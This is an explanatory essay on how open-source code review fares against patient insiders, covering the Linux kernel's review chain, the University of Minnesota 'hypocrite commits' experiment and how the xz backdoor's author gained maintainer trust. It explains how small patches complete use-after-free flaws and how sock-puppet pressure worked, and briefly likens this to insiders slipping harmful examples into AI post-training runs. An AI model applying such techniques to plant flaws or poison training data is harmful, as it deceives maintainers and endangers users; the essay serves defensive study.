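# Open-source code review against patient insiders: the hypocrite commits, the xz backdoor and what they teach reviewers of AI training

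## How open-source projects review code and whom they trust

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers and company employees write it together, mostly over the internet and often without ever meeting. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, cite an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain some open-source software. Anyone may also propose a change to a project by submitting a patch. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes and usually to publish releases, decides whether to take it. Before the maintainer decides, someone other than the author should read the patch, a step called code review.

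Code review mostly catches honest mistakes. It is less clear how well it stops people who mean harm. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux reviewers with a few small patches that hid flaws. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor (hidden functionality that gives access or control to whoever knows the trigger) in the compression library xz Utils. A contributor had put it there after more than two years of useful work.

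### From a patch to a user's machine

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, work largely by email. An author posts a patch to a public mailing list, where anyone may comment. *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the next steps. The maintainer responsible for the part of the kernel the patch changes, such as networking or memory management, takes it into a separate copy of the code. The patch then goes into linux-next, a shared test version where other developers can see how pending changes behave together. Finally, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project and is the only person who can merge changes into the official kernel, pulls it in. The patch is now a commit, an entry in the project's version history.

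Torvalds cannot read everything he pulls. For version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he picked only 112 of more than 9,500 patches himself. He sometimes looks closely at the rest, but he generally trusts his maintainers not to send him bad code, and they often trust other maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the "chain of trust". The few people who know the relevant code normally read a patch most closely, early in the process. If they don't, nobody further up is likely to do it instead.

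Most users get their software from releases rather than from the version history. A release starts with a release archive, a package of source files that the project publishes for others to build. A maintainer makes the archive, often with tools that add generated files such as build scripts. Przymus and Durieux note that the archive therefore normally differs from the version history. Reviewers read patches, but projects seldom make anyone responsible for comparing the finished archive with the approved patches.

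Linux distributions are the organisations that then assemble thousands of separate programs into operating systems people can install. In Debian, one of the oldest, each package has its own maintainer, who is not necessarily the person who writes the software (*Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, 2024). Debian's *Managing Packages* tells package maintainers to start from the original project's source archive and keep Debian's own changes in a separate file, so whatever is in the archive goes into the package. The package maintainer should check each new version for bugs, security holes and incompatibilities, which *On Package Freshness in Linux Distributions* (2020) describes as very time-consuming.

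The remaining steps are mostly automatic. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes them for Debian. The package maintainer cryptographically signs the package and uploads it to a central server. The server has it built for each type of processor, lists the results in a signed index with a digital fingerprint of every file, and copies everything to mirror sites around the world. The user's machine uses the signature and fingerprints to verify the download, then installs it. These checks establish that the user has the file Debian published, but they would all pass even if a Debian maintainer had uploaded a backdoored version in good faith.

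Delaying releases also gives some protection. Distribution maintainers interviewed for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) said that staged releases leave time for scrutiny, while fast package registries do not. On a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, a project's maintainer can release a new version to the public without going through a Debian-style packager, and programmers' tools may fetch it automatically.

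### Many reviewers, or one volunteer

Linus's law, an old saying about open source, holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The Linux kernel comes closest to having enough eyeballs. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers, 333 of them first-time contributors, in the version released that February. Of the patches, 56% carried a "Reviewed-by" line, which credits a named reviewer. The maintainers who accepted the other 44% may have read them without adding such a line. But the work of reviewing and accepting patches falls heavily on a few people. One reviewer, Charles Keepax, was credited on 310 patches, more than four a day over the 70-day cycle. One maintainer, Jakub Kicinski, signed off on 991 patches written by others.

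*Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 228 mailing-list discussions from 2024 about the kernel's memory management, containing 1,633 proposed patches. No one reviewed 53.2% of the patches, and maintainers answered only 23.2%. Many of these patches may never have entered the kernel, so the figures are better evidence of a shortage of reviewers than of unreviewed code in the kernel. In a separate sample of replies from 2015 to 2025, 40% dealt mainly with design and 8.2% with bugs or security, so even when a knowledgeable person reads a patch, the discussion is usually about something other than security.

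Review is more limited when a single volunteer maintains a library. No colleague reads the maintainer's own changes, and the maintainer must review outsiders' changes alone, perhaps while holding a full-time job elsewhere. One person had maintained xz Utils since 2009, with a community of about ten active people in its chat channel, and Linux distributions everywhere shipped it.

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, took the thousand most downloaded packages in each of four registries and traced the code changes in their latest updates back to the version history. Of the updates they could measure, 11% were fully reviewed and 36.5% were not reviewed at all. For 29.7% of the packages, they found no review in any of the updates. Typically, a small group ran these packages and reviewed patches from outsiders but not each other's code.

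Review is probably somewhat rarer than measured, because Imtiaz and Williams counted a change as reviewed if one account wrote it and a different account merged it, even if nobody commented on it. A change merged this way would count even if the person merging it hadn't read it. About 40% of the changes they classed as reviewed qualified only because two accounts were involved. Their method could also miss review that took place outside the tools they checked, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

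### Commit access

Commit access is the right to put changes directly into a project's official version history. Newcomers start without it and send patches to those who have it. Tan, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?*, examined 734 of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and found that only 43 of them published rules for obtaining commit access. In the typical project, fewer than 2% of developers who began without commit access ever received it.

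The written rules base promotion on visible work. Contributing code matters most, followed closely by reviewing other people's patches, and many projects want sustained participation. One project asks applicants to list five non-trivial patches that it accepted without modification. Another looks for six months of medium to large contributions. Candidates then nominate themselves or are nominated by an existing member or the community, and projects under a foundation usually want a sponsor. Tan and colleagues also followed promotions in two large projects, Node.js and Terraform, and found that practice broadly matched policy. Good code, active reviewing and work on related projects all improved a developer's chances.

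These are sensible tests of competence and manners but poor tests of intent, since someone planning to betray the project can pass all of them by doing the work well. A few projects favour employees of companies with a record of contributing, which is the closest any of the rules come to an identity check. Otherwise, a user name with a good history is often enough.

Projects also skip their own trust checks when they are short of help. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) examined volunteer groups that jointly maintain many packages. It reported a preliminary observation that these groups often bypass the usual trust-building when recruiting someone to take over a package. An abandoned package needs a new owner soon, and there may be only one candidate.

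What people with commit access can do depends on the project, and custom often limits them more than technical restrictions do. The kernel's guidelines require public discussion of patches before they go in. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Sound of Silence*, checked whether this happened by matching 30,396 commits from 2019 against the emails on about 200 mailing lists. They could match about 96%. The remaining 1,240 included some that their software had failed to match, 48 that Torvalds had added without posting them, and 40 from a single maintainer, who had not expected so many. Most of those 40 were small style changes, but some were invasive, and the maintainer agreed that those should have gone to the public list. When asked why they had skipped this step, maintainers usually said they had forgotten.

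Some of the unposted commits were kept private for legitimate reasons. Kernel developers fix serious security holes in private so that attackers do not learn of them before users have the fix, and 29 of the unposted commits were fixes of this kind. Others came from parts of the kernel that a single company maintains, where the author and the maintainer were colleagues and had apparently reviewed the work internally. A lack of public discussion is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, since developers often skip it for ordinary reasons, and a dishonest maintainer could give any of those reasons too.

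In smaller projects, it is often normal for a developer to commit changes without discussing them first. The same developer may also configure the automatic builds, run the website, answer mail to the contact address and pack the release archive. Packing the archive is especially important because distributions build from it.

### The patient insider

A patient insider is someone who does useful work for months or years to gain trust, then uses that trust to insert something harmful. Until the insider submits the harmful change, a project has no good way to tell them from a keen volunteer. Przymus and Durieux went through the xz attacker's whole record and concluded that, even in hindsight, much of it resembled the behaviour of an enthusiastic, skilled contributor.

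The patient insider differs from three other kinds of contributor. The first is an outsider who sends a bad patch and has no standing in the project. Their success depends on whether the patch looks plausible to a reviewer who has no obligation to them. The Minnesota researchers tested roughly this situation.

A thief who takes over a maintainer's account gains the maintainer's powers without earning them, but the real owner may notice strange activity and can lock the thief out. Stronger passwords and login checks help prevent account theft but do nothing against a patient insider, who is the rightful owner of the account. Imtiaz and Williams accordingly list stolen accounts separately from maintainers who go rogue and from projects whose owners were persuaded to hand them over. Requiring a second person to approve every change guards against the thief and the lone rogue maintainer, provided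 the second person really reads the change and is not a sock puppet, a false identity that the attacker also controls.

An honest contributor may write exactly the same flawed code as an attacker. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of this problem among twelve participants from six US government agencies. The participants thought the best way to plant a flaw was to copy a textbook example from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of typical programming errors, because the author could then claim to have made a common mistake if anyone objected. A reviewer can reject dangerous code without knowing the author's motive, but motive matters afterwards, when the project must decide whether to distrust everything else the author has contributed.

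### Three ways review can fail

When a harmful change reaches users despite review, at least one of three things has gone wrong.

1. **The reviewer misses the flaw.** A person reads the change and approves it. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of flawed changes that reviewers stop before acceptance.
2. **Nobody reviews the change.** A maintainer commits it directly, or a colleague approves it without reading. One participant at the government summit thought this was the usual state of open source and that no one was really looking at the code. The registry figures make that an exaggeration, but not a wild one.
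3. **What is reviewed is not what is shipped.** The reviewers may have done their work perfectly on files that differ from those the users receive.

The last of these leaves room for concealment, because innocent mismatches are so common that an attacker's extra file would not stand out. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of package updates contained at least one file absent from the version history. The share was 34.7% on npm and only 1.9% on Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. Much of the difference comes from how the languages work, since npm packages often contain code that a program has translated from another form. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of lingui-swc, an npm package whose published version contained files that did not appear when researchers rebuilt it from source. An extra step in the project's automatic release process had generated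 them.

Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. Even a skilled reviewer cannot catch a bad file that never comes up for review. Requiring two approvals for every commit does not protect an archive that one person packs by hand. And a project whose archive exactly matches its commit history will still ship any flaw its reviewers missed.

Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem. A few employees can change the data and settings that shape a model, for instance in a post-training run, which adjusts the model's behaviour after its initial training. Their colleagues have to approve those changes, and each of the three failures has a counterpart. A reviewer may overlook a harmful example among thousands of good ones, an engineer may start a run that nobody else has checked, or the run may use a different file from the one the reviewer approved. The basis for trust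 is different, though. Participants at the summit that Hamer and colleagues describe observed that buyers of commercial software know the vendor but cannot see how it made the product, whereas users of open source can see the work without knowing who is doing it. An AI company knows its employees' names, but outsiders cannot read the changes, so if a colleague misses a problem, there may be nobody at another firm to notice it by chance.

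## The University of Minnesota's hypocrite commits, 2020 to 2021

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, a professor there, sent the Linux kernel developers several small patches under false names. They wanted to know whether reviewers would approve a patch that fixed a minor problem but introduced a worse one. They called such a patch a hypocrite commit. The experiment is probably the best-known test of whether code review catches deliberate harm, but it was far too small to settle the question, and the researchers' account of it was wrong in several places.

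Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* assumes an outsider who can send only small patches, so its results have little bearing on patient insiders.

### How a small fix can complete a flaw

Many security flaws arise only when several conditions hold at once. A large program has many places where some of these conditions are present and others are missing. Wu and Lu call these immature vulnerabilities. Nothing is wrong with such code yet, so bug-finding tools may not report it. A later patch can supply the missing conditions. Because the others are already present, the patch may be only a line or two long and may look like an improvement.

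Their main example is a kind of flaw called a use-after-free. A program written in C, as the kernel is, has to request memory and free it afterwards. It finds the memory through a pointer, which holds the memory's address. In a use-after-free, the program frees the memory but keeps using the pointer. By then the system may have given the same memory to another part of the program, so the program reads or overwrites that part's data. The program often crashes, but an attacker who can influence what goes into the reused memory may be able to take control of the machine. The flaw has three conditions: something frees the memory, something uses it, and the use comes after the free.

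Wu and Lu illustrate this with CVE-2019-12819, an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws. It began as an earlier contributor's honest mistake, in code that registers a bus, a channel through which the kernel controls network hardware. The mistake worked like this:

1. The kernel keeps a reference count for the bus, which is the number of parts of the kernel still using it. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the bus's memory automatically.
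2. If registration failed, the original code reported an error and stopped without lowering the count. This looked like a leak, meaning memory that nothing would ever free.
3. The contributor added one line that lowered the count after a failure, which is the usual way to fix such a leak.
4. In this case, the line gave up the last reference. The count reached zero and the kernel freed the bus.
5. The function that had requested the registration then did its own cleanup. It used the bus, which no longer existed, and freed it a second time.

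The code already contained the later use, and the patch added the early free. The added line would have looked like a textbook fix to a reviewer. To see the fault, the reviewer had to know that the line could free the bus and that a different function would free it again. Error-handling code seldom runs, so testing was unlikely to expose the problem either, and the flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

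Wu and Lu argued that kernel developers make such flaws more likely by refusing preventive patches, which would remove an immature vulnerability before anyone completes it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, had already told Wu that this was untrue and pointed to years of added hardening features. His emails appear in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). Wu and Lu cited a rule that a patch "must fix a real bug", but that rule applies to the stable releases, which take a narrower range of changes than new versions do.

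### Five patches from two false names

Wu and Lu wrote that they sent three faulty patches from an anonymous Gmail account. Whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately revealed the fault, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. In all three cases, they wrote, the maintainer agreed to drop the faulty version, and none of the faulty patches became a commit. They simplified the code and removed function names before publishing, which made their account hard to check.

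That account doesn't match the emails, which the researchers released in April 2021. In May, Mason, Rostedt and colleagues reviewed the emails patch by patch in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), written for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers. The researchers had sent five patches under two false names, James Bond and George Acosta.

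| Patch | Sent in 2020 | False name | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 August | James Bond | Attempted an ordinary fix, outside the study | Maintainer ignored it |
| Console | 9 August | James Bond | Freed memory that other code still used | Maintainers rejected it |
| Encryption driver | 20 August | George Acosta | Added a harmless error message | Maintainer accepted it |
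| RapidIO driver | 20 August | George Acosta | Gave up a reference to a device, then used the device | Reviewer asked for changes; sender never replied |
| Flash memory driver | 21 August | James Bond | Gave up the same reference twice | Reviewer suggested changes; sender conceded the patch was wrong |

No maintainer approved any of the three faulty patches, so the researchers never reached the point at which they had planned to own up. Maintainers approved only the encryption driver patch. It printed an error message just after a step that disables a device. The researchers had expected the message to use memory that the kernel might already have freed, but disabling a device does not free the memory that describes it. Mason and colleagues concluded that the patch's author had tried to write a bad patch and failed because they did not understand how the kernel handles such devices. The paper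 nonetheless presents this patch as one of its three use-after-free cases. The researchers admitted in their disclosure that they should have explained that it was valid.

The same patch shows that the researchers' safety plan was unsound. The plan relied on their having time to object after a maintainer approved a patch and before it entered the code. The maintainer's first reply to this patch, a week after submission, was "Patch applied. Thanks." If the patch had contained the intended flaw, the maintainer would have committed it before the researchers could object.

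Maintainers caught the flaw in the console patch within about seven hours because the patch reminded one of them, Jiri Slaby, of a nearly identical one from 2019. Maintainers had accepted that earlier patch, then removed it because it caused a use-after-free. The researchers had not known about it.

Dan Carpenter replied to the RapidIO patch in under five hours. He pointed out a use-after-free in the function and explained how to reorganise the error handling. The researchers say he missed the use-after-free they had planted, in which the patch released a reference to a device and then used the device in an error message. His advice would have moved the release to after the message, which would have removed the planted flaw whether or not he had seen it.

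It may not have been a flaw. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, error27 (2021) complains of being blamed for missing a use-after-free that did not exist. The details match Carpenter's case. According to error27, the calling code holds its own reference to the device, so the count would not reach zero and the kernel would not free the memory early. The researchers heard this objection and still thought they were right.

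Miquel Raynal answered the flash memory patch after six days. He suggested moving the three added lines, which would have kept the fault. The sender then replied that the existing cleanup code already released the reference, called the patch "meaningless" and apologised. The researchers therefore identified this flaw themselves, although Mason and colleagues credit the maintainer with finding the patch incorrect.

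Mason and colleagues concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended". They described the outcomes accurately but gave the review process too much credit. Corbet (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, was more careful, though he also sat on the Board. He wrote that maintainers accepted none of the three, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question". Only the console patch clearly failed because a reviewer identified the planted bug. Reviewers held up the other two with fussy objections to how the code was organised. Such objections do offer real protection, since any objection keeps a flaw out for the time being. But a determined attacker would have made the requested changes and sent the patch again. The researchers did not try this, so nobody knows how a second round would have gone.

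The researchers say that they meant the firmware patch as a genuine fix and sent it from the James Bond account because they forgot to switch back. Its maintainer did not get to it for a few weeks. By then Kroah-Hartman had replied "Nice name..." to the console patch and kernel developers knew that James Bond was a false name, so the maintainer ignored the firmware patch. The warning did not reach Raynal, who still addressed his correspondent as James more than two weeks after Kroah-Hartman's remark and reviewed the faulty flash memory patch in good faith.

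### How little three patches can prove

Suppose that every patch of this kind has the same probability $p$ of acceptance and that each decision is independent. The probability that maintainers accept none of three is then $(1-p)^3$. This falls to 5% only when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

Three rejections out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true acceptance rate of up to 63%. To show that the rate was below 5%, the researchers would have needed 59 rejections in a row.

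Counting how often reviewers noticed the planted flaw gives no clearer a result. They noticed it in one of three patches, or one of two if error27 is right. For one in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Even these ranges assume that the three patches were typical of what an attacker would send, but one was a near-copy of a patch that the maintainers remembered well.

Both sides drew firmer conclusions than this allows. Wu and Lu wrote that they had shown hypocrite commits to be practical, although none succeeded in their experiment. The 2019 console patch was better evidence, because maintainers had accepted it. The Board treated the same three rejections as proof that review worked. Shape of Code's *software engineering experiments sell the idea not the results* (2021) harshly criticizes the paper's claim to have "measured and quantified the risks". It objects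 that the paper does not report what happened to the submissions, although there were only three to count.

viro (2021), commenting on *An update on the UMN affair*, asked why the researchers needed malicious patches at all. Nobody had shown that a deliberately bad patch looks any different to a reviewer from an accidentally bad one. Research into what makes reviewers less careful would be valuable, viro added, but it would need valid statistics and datasets of a decent size.

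### Catch rates from past mistakes

Wu and Lu did have a larger dataset, drawn from other people's honest mistakes. They collected use-after-free flaws in kernel patches from January 2015 to August 2020 and sorted them into two groups: flaws that maintainers had spotted during review, and flaws that had entered the kernel and come to light later. From these they calculated a catch rate:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{N_C}{N_C + N_E}$$

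Here $N_C$ is the number of flaws that maintainers caught and $N_E$ is the number that evaded them. Wu and Lu calculated the rate separately for several features that make a flaw harder to see.

| Feature of the flaw | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| The flaw is in error-handling code | 42.0% |
| Two pointers refer to the same memory | 38.4% |
| A function frees memory without its name suggesting so | 36.3% |
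| Concurrency: parts of the program run at the same time | 19.4% |
| The program chooses which function to call as it runs | 5 of 9 cases |

The low figure for concurrency is plausible. When two parts of a program run at once, their steps can interleave in many orders, perhaps only one of which causes a use-after-free. A reviewer reading the code from top to bottom may never think of that order.

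The gap between the baseline and the other rows may be partly an artefact. In a companion comparison of how long flaws survived, Wu and Lu excluded from the baseline any flaw found by fuzzing, an automated method that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. If they used the same baseline here, they removed some flaws that reviewers had missed, which would make the baseline catch rate too high. The survival comparison also ranks the features differently, although concurrency is worst on both measures. Flaws in error-handling code survived second longest, even though reviewers caught them more often than flaws involving shared memory or hidden frees. This makes sense, because a flaw in code that seldom runs can go unnoticed for years once it is past review.

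Wu and Lu called their percentages upper bounds because they reasoned that people had not yet found every flaw that got through, so the true $N_E$ must be larger and the true catch rate lower. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since people took five years to find CVE-2019-12819, and many flaws from the end of the study period would still have been undiscovered when Wu and Lu counted.

But $N_C$ is probably too small as well. It includes only flaws that a maintainer identified during review, so it misses those kept out because maintainers ignored the patch, rejected it for an unrelated reason or asked for a rewrite that happened to remove the flaw. The RapidIO and flash memory patches from the researchers' own experiment never entered the kernel, but neither would count as a caught use-after-free. Ignored patches alone could make the undercount large, because Lin and colleagues found no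 review for about half of the memory-management patches they sampled.

The two gaps bias the baseline in opposite directions. It would fall from 56.6% to about 39% if undiscovered flaws doubled $N_E$, and rise to about 72% if unrecorded rejections doubled $N_C$. Without knowing the size of either gap, nobody can call 56.6% an upper bound on the share of flawed patches that reviewers stop. The upper-bound argument works better if it covers only flawed patches that reviewers either accepted or rejected because of the flaw, but it still depends on Wu and Lu having found nearly all the recorded catches. Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter plants the flaws and knows how many there are.

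The people who introduced these flaws were not trying to hide them, but an attacker can choose the kind that reviewers miss most often and, as Wu and Lu point out, can try again after a rejection. If each attempt had an independent 56.6% chance of being stopped, at least one of three would get through about 82% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a sender caught once may find later patches ignored, as James Bond did. The attacker could then use another name, but would have to start again without a reputation.

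### The dispute over consent, and the ban

Objections began in November 2020, after Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. Linderud and Torres-Arias wrote *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. Two other security specialists, Sarah Jamie Lewis and René Mayrhofer, also signed it. The four argued that the researchers had experimented on people, the kernel's developers, with no sign of approval from an ethics board. They also feared that open-source developers would stop trusting academics.

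In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) answered that they had studied a process rather than individuals and had collected no personal information. The university's ethics board had agreed that the work was not human research, but Wu and Lu had gone to the board only after others raised the question. They apologised for wasting maintainers' time and said they could not think of a better method.

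In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the four signatories replied that wasting people's time also harms them, and that deceiving them calls for a still higher standard. The signatory thought researchers could forgo consent only in rare cases and under independent oversight, and could not exempt themselves. Another commenter found it absurd to treat a bad patch like a medical experiment, and compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. A third pointed out that someone senior at the company authorises those emails. The critics' argument is stronger, because the process that Wu and Lu studied consisted of people reading and answering emails, and one of those people had spent time teaching an apparent beginner who already knew the patch was bad.

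*An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that all four of the conference's reviewers had recommended accepting the hypocrite commits paper, two of them weakly, which put it in the top 5% of submissions.

The dispute resumed after Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, posted a poor patch on 6 April 2021, based on the output of a new bug-finding tool. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), kernel developer Leon Romanovsky then looked at four patches by Pakki that maintainers had already accepted and reported that three added security holes. Kroah-Hartman concluded that the experiment was still running, told maintainers to reject patches from the university's email addresses by default, and prepared to remove 190 earlier commits.

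Kroah-Hartman was mistaken about the new patches, which Pakki had sent in good faith, as the Board soon accepted. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirms that the deception was limited to four patches in August 2020, one of them valid. Pavel Machek, another kernel developer, noted that on 29 April Kroah-Hartman was still alleging that the university's commits in general were made in bad faith, and asked whether the kernel community owed an apology of its own. The ban also suited the original offence poorly, since the researchers had used Gmail accounts rather than university ones.

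Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April. They explained in a letter to the conference that they had used the kernel community as a subject without its knowledge or permission, and that they did not want others to copy their method (Wu and Lu, 2021). They did not mention the errors in their account of the experiment. The incident also damaged trust in contributors outside the university. Guenter Roeck, a kernel maintainer whom Edge quotes, said that he was now much less inclined to accept small fixes from people he did not know, which makes it harder for honest newcomers to contribute.

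### The re-review of 435 commits

Once they suspected the Minnesota group, kernel developers had to decide what to do about years of its earlier work. They could not simply remove it all, because most of the commits fixed real problems. So they read them again. The re-review took about two weeks, and Mason and colleagues thanked 85 developers for helping. It covered 435 commits:

- 349 were correct.
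- 39 needed repair.
- 25 had been faulty, but other developers had already fixed or removed them.
- 12 no longer mattered, because the code they changed had since left the kernel.
- 9 came from the university's developers before the research group existed, and caused no obvious problems.
- 1 was incorrect, and its author asked for its removal.

The 39 include the encryption driver patch, which was not faulty. The developers removed it because kernel rules do not allow contributions under a false name. That leaves 38 faulty commits in the group, and adding the 25 and the 1 brings the total to 64. About 15% of these commits were therefore faulty when maintainers accepted them. The last of the 64 was one of Pakki's patches from April 2021, submitted as a fix for a use-after-free.

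These commits were unusual, so their error rate does not represent the kernel as a whole. Most were small fixes for problems that the group's own research tools had found, often in obscure code, and a faulty fix is not always a security hole. Still, none of the 64 was part of the hypocrite experiment, and developers had dealt with only 25 of them in their ordinary work before the scandal. Some of the other faults had been in the kernel for more than two years.

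Wu and Lu's own data suggest that experienced developers make such mistakes too. They found 138 catalogued security flaws that small patches had introduced. Kernel maintainers wrote 37.3% of those patches, compared with 47.8% of small patches in general, so they introduced such flaws at a lower rate than other contributors.

When a well-meaning contributor produces faulty patches at this rate, a few more faults are poor evidence of malice. Someone who planted a flaw in every tenth patch could have a better record than the Minnesota group. Reviewers can also mistake honest faults for an attack. Romanovsky inferred an attack after seeing three bad patches out of four, but the cause was a tool that produced poor results.

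Kernel developers expect even trusted people to make mistakes. While the experiment was under way, Wu wrote to Kroah-Hartman under his own name, asking how maintainers guard against malicious contributors. Kroah-Hartman replied that he trusted people to "be around to fix it" when they got something wrong. A patient insider can also meet that standard by fixing their own mistakes until they introduce a flaw on purpose.

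## How strangers gained control of xz and event-stream

The Minnesota researchers only sent patches, but the xz attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, became the project's second maintainer before publishing the backdoored release in February 2024. In 2018, another stranger had gained control of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, within weeks. The maintainers, Lasse Collin of xz and Dominic Tarr of event-stream, gave them access for reasons that seemed good at the time. As far as anyone knows, neither stranger stole a password.

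Collin and a few helpers designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and he then maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses public emails and commits to trace Jia Tan's rise. Collin later reread Jia Tan's commits one by one and published his notes on Tukaani, the project's website.

### Trust earned by useful work

On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent their first patch to the xz mailing list, adding a small settings file for text editors. A month later they sent a fix for a build problem. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged one of their patches for the first time. It added checks for missing data. By the end of April he had accepted four.

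Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* credits the Jia Tan account with more than 500 patches to several projects, starting in early 2022. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches to xz, and Przymus and Durieux thought the reviews were reasonable even on complicated code.

Przymus and Durieux traced how Jia Tan's work changed over time, using 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. In 2022, Jia Tan mostly contributed code. In 2023, they took over most of the maintenance, including translations, the build system and the automated tests. They returned to coding in early 2024, shortly before the attack. Over the whole period, Jia Tan changed more lines of documentation and translations than of source code. Such work is tedious and reviewers seldom look at it closely, so it was an easy way to become indispensable.

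Most of Jia Tan's work was also good. In his notes, Collin marked many of the commits as OK. Others had ordinary faults, such as a memory leak or a copying mistake, which he or Jia Tan fixed. Collin had asked for one of the largest changes, a faster way of decompressing data, and he still thinks it is good.

Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024. Collin, writing under his user name Larhzu, gives the same number on a page of facts about the attack. Jia Tan made hundreds of changes to xz, and even a perfect reviewer who read every one made before 2024 would probably have found only honest-looking work. The count excludes the code that activated the backdoor, which Jia Tan put in the release archives but never in the version history.

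### Complaints from people nobody knew

In April 2022, Jia Tan sent the mailing list a patch for a new feature. Within days, someone called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not accepted it. Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, but the copies Securelist reproduces are timestamped 27 and 28 April. By late June, Kumar had sent six such emails in two discussions.

A second stranger, Dennis Ens, wrote on 19 May to ask whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future, because his own resources were too limited.

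The tone then got worse. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that nothing would happen until the project had a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later, Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June, Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, then gave it as a reason for him to hand over one of the two versions. The next day, Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they couldn't commit the patch themselves. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

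Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. Cox cites a finding by the journalist Brian Krebs that many of the email addresses in this campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Their owners never wrote to the xz list again. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* examined complainants who used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and found that their encryption keys dated from the day of the user's first post or a few days earlier. This is only suggestive, because users can replace their keys, so an account may be older than its key. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts. An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern looked like a network of false accounts but could still be a coincidence.

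The pressure on Collin may have mattered less than Cox's statement that it worked suggests. Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, in reply to a fairly polite question and before Kumar had called for a new maintainer. The first clear sign that Jia Tan had commit access came more than seven months later. Collin already trusted Jia Tan, and the emails may only have made him act sooner.

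But they did change how Collin's situation looked. Ens wrote that "the community desires more", and Collin had few other opinions to weigh against that claim. The mailing list had 29 active users before this period. Eight new ones then appeared, and six of those were never active again. In a project this small, two rude strangers could seem to represent the community, though they would have been easy to ignore in the Linux kernel.

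### Help for a tired volunteer

Kumar and Ens were complaining about a real problem. Collin himself said that emails were waiting for replies, and only Jia Tan was offering much help. In September 2022, Jia Tan began telling the mailing list what the next version would contain. On 30 December, they merged a batch of commits directly into the project, the first clear evidence that they had commit access. According to Przymus and Durieux, Jia Tan gradually took over much of Collin's work on documentation, translations, releases and users' questions.

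Each of these handovers saved Collin time, but he kept checking the work. His notes on 2023 record many corrections, and he reverted changes he disliked. He recalls that he eventually "gave in" twice, once when Jia Tan wanted some tests to use the library's internal files, and once over additions to its programming interface that Collin considered useless. Neither change was dangerous, but an exhausted reviewer will probably sometimes give in to a persistent and otherwise helpful colleague, and the change he accepts could be harmful.

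### Control over who hears about problems

Jia Tan also gained influence over the places where someone might report a fault:

- On 30 November 2022, Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both of them.
- On 20 March 2023, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free automated testing service for open-source projects, so that it sent them the bugs it found in xz.
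- After the project moved to GitHub, Jia Tan made a form for reporting problems that gave their own email address instead of Collin's.
- On 7 July 2023, Jia Tan turned off a feature called ifunc in the version of xz that OSS-Fuzz tested. The backdoor later relied on this feature.
- On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the xz web page to GitHub, where they could edit it.

A project could have good reasons for any of these changes. The move to GitHub brought in experienced developers, and Przymus and Durieux found that 13 of the 17 people active there in the first few months had accounts from before 2021. But together, the changes meant that a worried user was likely to reach Jia Tan, who could explain the problem away.

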